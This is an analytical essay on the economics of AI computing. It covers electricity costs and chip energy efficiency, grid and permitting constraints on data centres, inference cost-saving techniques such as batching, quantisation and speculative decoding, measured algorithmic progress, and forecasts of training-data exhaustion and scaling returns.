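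Electricity's share of the total cost will grow if chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. In 2024 Epoch AI assumed that computing per dollar doubles every two years and computing per watt every three. On those assumptions, a dollar's worth of chips would need twice as much power by 2030, and supplying that power, including building gas plants, would add 40% to the cost of the chips instead of 20%. At more recent growth rates of 49% a year for computing per dollar and 40% for computing per watt, electricity's share would rise more slowly, from 7% to about 12% in ten years.

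If chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient but every other cost per operation kept falling 1.3x a year, the total cost of an operation would still fall about 7x in ten years, compared with 14x if energy costs fell at the same rate as the others.

### Operations and answers per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so operations per second per watt equals operations per joule. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, this measure doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 (59% a year) and every 2.7 years after that (29% a year). For GPUs used to train AI models, Epoch AI found growth of 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now gives roughly 40% a year for AI hardware, though the two figures may not cover the same chips.

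Making data centre buildings more efficient can save little more energy. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, notes that the largest historical saving came from moving work out of inefficient company data centres into modern cloud facilities, and new AI capacity starts out in modern facilities. With an overhead of 14% on top of the computers' own power use, even a building with no overhead would cut total use by only 12%.

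Better models also get more useful work out of each joule. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20 small models, most of which fit on a laptop or workstation, on about a million chat and reasoning questions. They recorded how often each model answered correctly, or at least as well as a much larger model, and how much power the chip drew. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3x from the best pairing of model and chip in 2023 to the best in 2025. They attribute 3.1x to models and 1.7x to hardware.

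Accuracy rose 3.1x, from 23.2% to 71.3%. It can't exceed 100%, so on these questions it can rise by at most another 1.4x. Average power draw fell by a factor of 1.7, from about 290 watts to 170.

Accuracy per watt also ignores how long an answer takes. The newer chip was also faster, so energy per question fell 5.9x and accuracy per joule, which is more relevant to an electricity bill, rose 18x. But the 2023 chip, Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000, has a datasheet from 2019, so the hardware gain covers more than two years of progress. The models also answered one question at a time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when handling 64 questions at once, so the results are a poor guide to what large providers spend on power.

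The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least 10x a year. It adds that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. Total energy use can therefore rise steeply even as each fixed task needs less.

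### How far chips are from the physical floor

Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The minimum is known as Landauer's limit:

**minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) treats a token as 12 bits and compares the minimum for those bits with the 1.8 joules a model typically uses to produce one. The model uses 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum.

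That gap greatly overstates the room for improvement, because producing a token takes around 10¹² operations, each of which erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit operation needs at least 30 transistor switches. If each switch erases one bit, Landauer's limit allows about 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 500,000 times what an H100 achieves after adjusting for its use of 16-bit numbers.

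CMOS, the present transistor technology, will reach its own limit much sooner. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. Chips also spend much of their energy charging the wires between transistors, and this energy depends on the length of the wire and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips can run below about 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They set a plausible range for each of these quantities, drew random values from the ranges and calculated the resulting efficiency. Their central estimate for the limit is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, and one standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

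A 207-fold gain over the H100 takes 16 years at 40% a year and 21 years at 29%. If the limit is five times closer or further away, the date moves by about five or six years. The estimate applies to chips that lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. It leaves out reversible designs, which would recover some of that energy but have proved very hard to build.

At the central limit, a dollar of electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh would buy about 10²² operations. A dollar of H100 rental in November 2026 bought about 10¹⁸ at peak speed. So within the next decade, the physics of energy is unlikely to stop the cost per operation from falling.

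### Connecting the power

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data puts the share at 5% in the United States, with AI probably at around 2%. The IEA had projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, and its November 2026 projection is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

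Enlit World reports that the IEA's projected 950 TWh includes 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres. That would triple their use, which means growth of about 25% a year. If operations per joule improve by 40% a year, AI computing could grow about 1.7x a year. The world's 8-bit AI computing capacity grew 2.6x in the year to November 2026. If the IEA is right, that growth has to slow considerably, however cheap each operation becomes.

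New sites have to wait for both grid connections and equipment. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide. The queues include wind, solar and storage projects, and data centres account for less than half of the total. The IEA thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. Equipment deliveries are harder to speed up. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's findings, reports waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines, and adds that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

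Many American developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating power on site, usually from gas. They have proposed 70 GW of this capacity, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. It calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant must have 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because machines fail and AI workloads fluctuate. These plants also need turbines, so developers compete with utilities for scarce equipment.

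Announced plans are a poor guide to future supply. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. Only a quarter of the planned power would end up in use.

### Local opposition

Permission to build is also becoming harder to get. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists permitting rules, political opposition and grid capacity among the tightening constraints in the United States. According to the newsletter article *AI is not hiking your electricity bill*, 70% of Americans oppose data-centre construction in their neighbourhood, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium. Resistance to AI construction became an issue in the November 2026 elections, and Phillips expects the regulatory pushback to make AI more expensive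 to provide. Lawsuits are already challenging data-centre moratoria as unconstitutional. It is too early to tell how many new state rules will result from the elections.

The effect on AI depends on whether the rules raise costs or stop construction. TrendForce reports that in March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the generation and grid upgrades that their data centres need, even if they use less power than planned. Rules of this kind raise a cost that is small to begin with. Under a moratorium, however, a developer can't pay to proceed and has to build somewhere else.

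### Epoch AI's 2030 forecast so far

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast how much power AI developers could get by 2030. It expected US data-centre capacity to grow about 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, roughly in line with what utilities and analysts were predicting. Subtracting 60 GW for other uses left 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run spread over several sites, that run could use 8 GW. The forecast range was 2 to 45 GW for a multi-site run and 1 to 5 GW for a single campus.

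| | Forecast for 2030 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1.25 GW running |
| AI data centres in the US | about 30 GW | 15.7 GW at 99 tracked sites, most of them American |

Total capacity is ahead of the forecast, which started from 3 GW at the end of 2023 and implied about 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI counts 15.7 GW, which includes some foreign sites but omits many smaller sites and the power used for cooling. The forecast was deliberately cautious, since it assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities expected. The 8 GW figure remains untested.

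The largest campus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, reached the bottom of the forecast range about four years early. Reaching the top may take longer than the recent trend suggests. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 4 GW in the spring of 2028. But the largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 GW when it is complete in the second quarter of 2028. Its schedule has already slipped, as Epoch AI had expected in late 2025 that it would be fully operational by September 2027.

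### Can buyers pay to avoid the wait?

Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power, because power costs so much less. The data-centre model supports this. Leaving a finished 1 GW site idle for a month wastes about $660 million in chips, buildings and other fixed costs, which is more than a full year of electricity would cost. Its owner would therefore gain by paying several times the normal rate for electricity to start sooner. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site online in 122 days. Ostrovsky also says that American grids could accommodate another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at times of peak demand, but concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

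But what works for one buyer may not work for all of them. A company that outbids others for a turbine gets its power sooner, but the others wait longer, and total supply grows only when manufacturers expand. The IEA's projections are evidence that money alone has not removed the constraint. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026, yet its central projection for 2030 stayed close to the one it made in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. These include memory and chip packaging, so power is only part of the explanation.

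A single well-funded company can mostly pay to shorten the wait for power, but power probably limits the growth of the industry as a whole until factories, power lines and connection rules catch up. Such a limit would affect AI prices mainly through economic rents, because chips that already have power become more valuable when new ones can't be connected. With no new power, operators could still increase their computing by about 40% a year if they kept replacing old chips with the most efficient new ones, but they would have to retire hardware that still worked.

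## Doing the same task with less computing

An operator who can't get more chips or power can still serve more customers if each task takes less computing. In the price data, these savings account for the fall of about 3x a year that remains after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues divide the methods into two groups: those that reduce the number of active parameters a model needs for a given quality, and those that make each parameter cheaper to run. A model can also use fewer tokens to answer.

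### Smaller and sparser models

By the 2N rule, replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion one cuts the operations per token tenfold. Distillation makes such replacements possible, often by training the small model on the large model's written-out reasoning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference computing tenfold through distillation and longer training takes 10 to 100 times as much training computing. The developer recovers the extra computing only if enough people use the model.

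Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so small models would probably not keep improving for long if large ones stopped improving. Epoch AI raises two problems that limit how far developers can shrink a copy that has to do real work, a minimum size for general agents and the brittleness of heavily distilled models.

A mixture-of-experts model uses fewer operations per token than an ordinary model of the same size. Most of its parameters are in blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a model has 10 billion shared parameters and 160 billion in experts, an eighth of which are active for each token. Each token then uses 10 + 160/8 = 30 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the 170 billion that an ordinary model of this size would use.

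Memory reads limit this saving. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) shows that different users' tokens activate different experts. If routing is random, a batch of only 32 requests in this example activates about 99% of them. The chips must then read nearly all 170 billion parameters at every step while doing arithmetic for 30 billion per token. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the provider needs almost six times as many simultaneous requests as for an ordinary model, which favours companies with many customers.

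### Less chip time per parameter

Batching, or serving many requests with each reading of the parameters, works best at a particular batch size. Erdil calculates it as the size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

**best batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second / (2 × bytes read per second)**

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, larger batches stop saving money at about 300 requests, or 2 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²). Beyond that, they only make users wait longer. With chips at $2 an hour and an allowance for speeds below the peak, the chip time for a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $31 per million tokens for a single user and $0.11 with a full batch. Real savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, when perfect sharing would have cut it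 by a factor of 6.

Providers rarely get near the $0.11 minimum, because customers also want speed. To generate text faster, a provider splits the model across several chips, which have to exchange results many times for every token. Each exchange can take tens of microseconds, even when it carries little data, so beyond some number of chips, adding more slows the model down. Erdil calculated the cheapest set-up for each speed and then estimated from market data how much customers value speed. For Llama 3 70B, the best compromise was 83 tokens a second at $0.70 per million tokens, about six times the minimum. Customers who can wait, such as those running jobs overnight, could in principle save much of that difference.

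Lower precision reduces the number of bytes the chips must read. In Erdil's model, storing the parameters of Llama 3 70B in 8 bits instead of 16 cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.37, and using 4 bits cuts it to $0.23. The second halving reduces the cost by less than the first (1.6x compared with 1.9x), partly because the intermediate results stay at 16 bits. Speed also rises from 83 to 122 tokens a second. Since 4-bit numbers leave little room for further cuts, most of this gain is available only once.

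Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each reading. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. The rule for accepting tokens guarantees the same distribution of outputs as the large model would produce alone. If each drafted token has a probability *a* of being accepted and the draft is *g* tokens long, then

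**average tokens per pass of the large model = (1 − a^g) / (1 − a)**

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the pair of models produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds for the large model and 1 for the small one, the pair needs 15 milliseconds for those 3.4 tokens, or 4.5 per token, compared with 10 for the large model alone. At this acceptance rate, a longer draft can't raise the average above 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 within the Llama family.

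The main benefit of a drafting model is speed. In Erdil's model, adding one raises Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B becomes twice as fast but 12% more expensive.

### Long conversations

While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Providers can also keep the cache between requests, which is why they can charge less for cached input. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its history. The model receives 2.55 million input tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. OpenAI charges $8 per million ordinary input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.40 per million cached ones, so the input would cost $20.40 without caching and about $1.80 with it.

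The chips still have to read the cache for every new token, and batching doesn't help because each user has a different cache. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of history, the chips read 36 gigabytes to produce one more token, which costs at least $6.06 per million tokens in most situations. DeepSeek-V3 lowers that cost to about $1 by compressing its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, but its attention mechanism, the part that processes earlier text, needs roughly four times as much arithmetic.

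Sparse attention cuts cache reads further by using only some of the earlier tokens. A model that reads 5,000 of 100,000 earlier tokens reads a twentieth of the cache. The model can miss something important if it selects the wrong tokens, and the method saves little on short prompts.

### Shorter reasoning

The fall from 43 million to 5 million tokens on FrontierMath shows how much computing shorter reasoning can save. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models seem to be getting better at reasoning within a single pass, without writing out the steps, but that may require larger models, which cost more per token. Many tasks also have a minimum length. An agent that repairs software, for example, still has to read the files and run the tests.

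Longer reasoning can also cancel savings made elsewhere. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, came out within eight months of the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and outperformed it, despite being trained with a tenth of the computing. But it cost more to use, because it generated many more tokens and providers charged a similar price per token.

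### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate draws on the scores of 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023, at predicting text from Wikipedia and a newspaper corpus. They adapted the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues so that the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grew by a constant percentage each year. The fitted growth rates measure how much more a given model size and dataset achieved each year. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out reasoning and other later improvements.

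*Efficiency vs Capability* combines this rate with three others. It gives the price-based estimate half the weight, because only that one concerns inference, and the other three a sixth each.

| What researchers measured | Period | Annual factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference computing for a fixed GPQA-Diamond score, from prices | 2024 to 2025 | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| Training computing for fixed accuracy in text prediction | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
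| Training computing for fixed accuracy in image recognition | from 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x |
| Training gains that are the same at every scale | 2012 to 2023 | 1.09x | none given |
| Pooled rate | | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

The weights are a matter of judgement. Swapping those of the highest and lowest estimates would reduce the pooled rate from 2.5x to 1.7x.

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly newer models match older ones with less training computing. This method uses an index of ten benchmarks and tracks, for each level of the index, the least training computing any model had used to reach it by each date. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold a year in an average weighted toward levels with more data. These rates include gains from distillation and reasoning, which the older estimates leave out.

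Critics doubt that the method is reliable, because the rates for individual levels run from 2x to 30,000x a year. Excluding Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the most obvious possible causes because they used unusually large amounts of computing, makes little difference. The average is still 44x and the median doesn't change. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers of later models had more reason to train for these benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training computing with inference computing, which the calculation ignores. Even so, one of the critics predicted that the computing needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13x in the following year, not far below the 20x that the method's defender expected. The two disagreed mainly about how much of such a fall counts as algorithmic progress.

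The catch-up rate probably overstates how fast prices fall. The Qwen example shows that a model can be ten times cheaper to train and still cost more to run.

### Gains that need scale

The 1.09x in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions made algorithms more efficient. The rates of Ho and colleagues imply a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. To try to reproduce it, Gundlach's team took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing. Together, they made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlapped.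 Even with published estimates for better data and other changes the team couldn't test, the total at small scale stayed below 100x.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The advantage was 7.9x for an easy target and 29x for a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352x gain from the switch to transformers. The better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced contributes another 3.7x, and improvements that help equally at all scales contribute 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the total depends on scale. A developer who had kept training with 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20x over the whole period, less than from better hardware.

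When a design's advantage depends on scale, growth in computing can look like continued invention. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in training computing. The computing used to train notable models has grown 4.1x a year, so the measured advantage grows about 1.5x a year even if nobody invents anything else. If training computing stopped growing, so would this advantage. For the same reason, the measured rate of progress depends on which design is used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

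The result is more convincing as a warning than as a measurement. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352x figure is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The experiments also leave out distillation and reinforcement learning. Distillation passes gains that first appeared in large models on to small ones, which may explain how small models could catch up so fast after 2023 even if progress at small scale is slow.

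*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is less pessimistic. It suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected computing to keep growing and looked for ways to use it. If that growth stopped, they could look for savings at a fixed scale instead. Nobody has tested this, because computing has grown throughout the period. A forecast in which chips or power become scarce should therefore not assume that algorithms will keep improving at 2.5x or 3x a year.

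### How much is left to save

A one-time saving speeds up the trend for a year or two and then stops contributing. The threefold gain from moving to 4 bits, for example, equals about one year of progress at 3.2x a year. After ten years at that rate, a fixed task would need about 110,000 times less computing. If all of that came from smaller models, a 70-billion-parameter model would shrink to about 600,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest networks in the scaling experiments. Even if shorter reasoning and more efficient processing each cut computing by 10x, the model would have to do the same work with 62 million parameters, which is very hard to believe if the work requires knowing a large number of facts.

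At 2.5x a year, with the same contribution from the other two, the model would shrink about 95-fold, which is less far-fetched. Llama 3.2 3B matched GPT-3's MMLU score with less than a fiftieth of the parameters, although that test may overstate the ability of small models.

The arithmetic applies to one fixed task. A newly achieved capability usually starts with a large model that reasons at length, so its computing can be cut further than that of a capability small models acquired years ago. This would help explain why prices have fallen fastest at the highest scores. A forecaster can reasonably expect fast savings in the first few years after a capability appears, but sustaining them for a decade would require new kinds of methods. Gundlach and colleagues mention designs that generate many tokens in parallel, which would reduce the amount of memory read per token.

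### AI as the researcher

Efficiency could also improve faster if AI systems found the improvements themselves. Models that need less computing would let a laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would reduce the computing needed still further. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives two conditions for this loop to sustain itself without more computing or staff: efficiency must double at least once for each doubling of cumulative research, and agents must take over new kinds of research task fast enough. The first condition is harder to meet. With efficiency growing 2.5x a year and research staff 2.4x, each doubling of research has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations.

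That result depends on the efficiency rate, and the pooled rate mostly reflects years in which computing was growing. If the gains that need scale stopped, the 1.07 would drop to about 0.1 and the loop would die out. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need. A shortage of it could slow research even if agents supplied unlimited labour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on what agents contribute now. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the work most likely to make models cheaper to serve. The figures also measure completed tasks, not how much faster research progresses. If agents did half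 of all research work instantly, the other half would still limit the speed-up to 2x.

So far, there is little public evidence of acceleration. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation up to August, and calls this something of a puzzle. In January, researchers had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. The public record leaves out work that laboratories keep private, but Google DeepMind reported in October that, according to its internal data, its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

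A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if new savings are getting harder to find and AI is compensating for that. In that case, the measured trend already includes the effect of AI-assisted research, and a forecaster who adds a further speed-up for it would count some progress twice.

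## Training data and diminishing returns to scale

A developer can use the computing it saves to train a better model, but each further gain costs more than the last. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an idea of how much more. In their formula, the size and data penalties add up to the reducible error, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69. If a developer always splits its computing C between parameters and training tokens in the best proportion, then

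**reducible error is proportional to 1 / C^(αβ/(α + β))**

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.154. Halving the reducible error therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much computing.

A developer with a constant budget has to wait until computing is 90 times cheaper. That takes about 11 years if chip price-performance improves by 49% a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, and 16 years at the long-run rate of 32%. If training algorithms also improve by 2.7x a year, the wait shrinks from 11 years to about three. That is probably optimistic, since some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger.

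The exact numbers depend on constants that turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* traced the problem to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. It estimated α = 0.35 and β = 0.37 from 240 reconstructed training runs. With these values, halving the reducible error takes about 49 times as much computing instead of 90. But the new fit also raises the estimated minimum loss from 1.69 to 1.82, so less error is left to remove. Cutting Chinchilla's loss by 0.1, which would make the correct token about a tenth more probable, takes roughly 30 times the computing with the original constants and 300 times with the new ones.

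### Larger models on the same text

Both versions assume that the supply of text keeps up with computing. The best way to use more computing is to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed. A developer that quadruples its computing every year therefore needs about twice as much text each year. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), computing for the first stage of training grows about 4x a year, but the amount of text on the web grows by only 3% a year.

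Suppose a developer has the best balance of parameters and data and then runs out of new text. It can still train larger models, but they reduce only the size penalty. With the original constants, the reducible error falls as follows:

| Training computing | Fall in error if data also grows | Fall in error if data stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 30% | 25% |
| 100x | 51% | 36% |
| 1,000x | 65% | 41% |
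| 10,000x | 76% | 43% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

Without new data, the first tenfold increase still works nearly as well, but the fourth has almost no effect. With the re-estimated constants, the ceiling is 51%.

Fixed data also makes models more expensive to run. When training compute grows tenfold, the model becomes 2.8 times as large if the data can grow too. If the data is fixed, the model becomes ten times as large, so it needs ten times as many operations per token. A shortage of text would therefore raise the frontier price even before progress stopped.

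### When public text runs out

The best-known forecast of that shortage has changed a great deal. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected the size of training datasets in two ways, by continuing the historical growth rate and by calculating how much text developers would need for the computing power they were likely to have. They compared both projections with the amount of text in existence. They estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2023 and 2027, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

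Datasets reached nine trillion words, or about 12 trillion tokens, on the forecast schedule. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Training didn't stall, because the forecast had underestimated how much text was usable.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised their estimate of the usable stock to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, in a revision under the same title. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections, which increased the estimate fivefold. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another 2 to 5. With datasets growing 2.4x a year, 15 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion in less than three and a half years. The median forecast for exhaustion was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. If developers used five times the usual number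 of tokens per parameter, to make models cheaper to run, the forecast was 2027.

By late 2026, the range of dates that the 2024 forecast gave for exhausting the supply of training data had begun, but the forecast is hard to check because developers of leading models often keep the size of their datasets secret. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that the field is entering a data-constrained period. They cite the 2024 forecast as predicting exhaustion in 2026, but that year is the early end of its range.

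The market for text offers indirect evidence of a data shortage. In July 2026, 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. Companies are evidently willing to pay for good text, but they may not have used up the rest.

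Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private text from social media and messaging apps could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies hold the data. Paying people to write is even less practical. Ten million full-time typists could produce 70 trillion words a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

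### Training on the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is another pass through the old. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models and fitted a formula for what repetition is worth:

**effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))**

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, so the repeated data is almost as useful as new data. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and the limit is 16 times, however many passes are made. In one test, a model trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one pass.

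Too much repetition does harm, because the model starts to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues found that with 200 million tokens, the standard method eventually got worse with more passes or more parameters. They fixed this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimate that, with unlimited computing, the two methods together would match the standard one using 5.17 times less text. An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run, but distilling it into a single model an eighth of its size kept 83% of the benefit, leaving the extra expense mainly in training.

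Baron and colleagues got similar results with 100 million tokens. An earlier method did best at 10¹⁹ operations, with a loss of 3.35, and got worse with more computing. Their method reached 3.27 with the same computing and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. These experiments show that extra computing can still help when text is scarce. But Llama 3's dataset was 150,000 times as large, and nobody has shown publicly that the gains hold at that scale. Ordinary repetition of text can't extend the exhaustion date much further, since the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes it.

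Choosing better data may matter more than adding more of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public datasets with each year's published methods. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were fairly easy, and small models miss gains that appear only in larger ones, so the balance could be different in a large laboratory. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency often include gains from better data, so if developers ran out of ways to improve their datasets, the rate of 2.7x a year used in the three-year calculation would probably fall too.

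### Synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Developers can also have a model write training text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on web pages, web pages rephrased by another model, generated textbooks, and mixtures of these. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and generated textbooks alone were worse.

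The speed-up is probably smaller for leading developers. Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so rephrasing may have done some of the cleaning that developers already do by other means. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and synthetic text seemed less useful for larger models. They found no sign that rephrased text degraded a model trained on it once. The risk is greater when each model in a series learns from the previous one's output, because the text can become more uniform and less realistic.

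Rephrasing documents into synthetic training text adds little to the compute needed to train a large model. Generators with about 8 billion parameters worked as well as larger ones, and a model of that size needs 16 billion operations to write a token under the 2N rule (two operations per parameter). Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 420 billion operations per token. If a third of the training text is synthetic, writing it adds a little over 1% to the training compute, or perhaps 3% if we include the compute the generator uses to read the original documents.

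Reinforcement learning replaces text with tasks whose answers a program can check. Villalobos and colleagues considered model-generated data most promising in fields with such tasks, including mathematics, programming and games. The supply of attempts grows with computing, but each attempt takes a lot of computing for what the model learns from it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to write a 10,000-token solution, and the simplest check determines only whether the answer is right. The same computing would train the model on 3,300 tokens of ordinary text, each with a known correct answer. Returns diminish here too, as in OpenAI's results for o1, and many kinds of work have no cheap, reliable check.

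### Do cheap models catch up?

*Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues, argues that if each improvement costs more than the last, a developer with a small budget might eventually build models nearly as good as those of a developer with a large one. The paper compares a developer with a constant $1,000 budget to one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after three years and shrinks to 0.09 after ten. By then the second developer is spending over $300 million on a model that gives the correct token only about 9% more probability than the first developer's model does.

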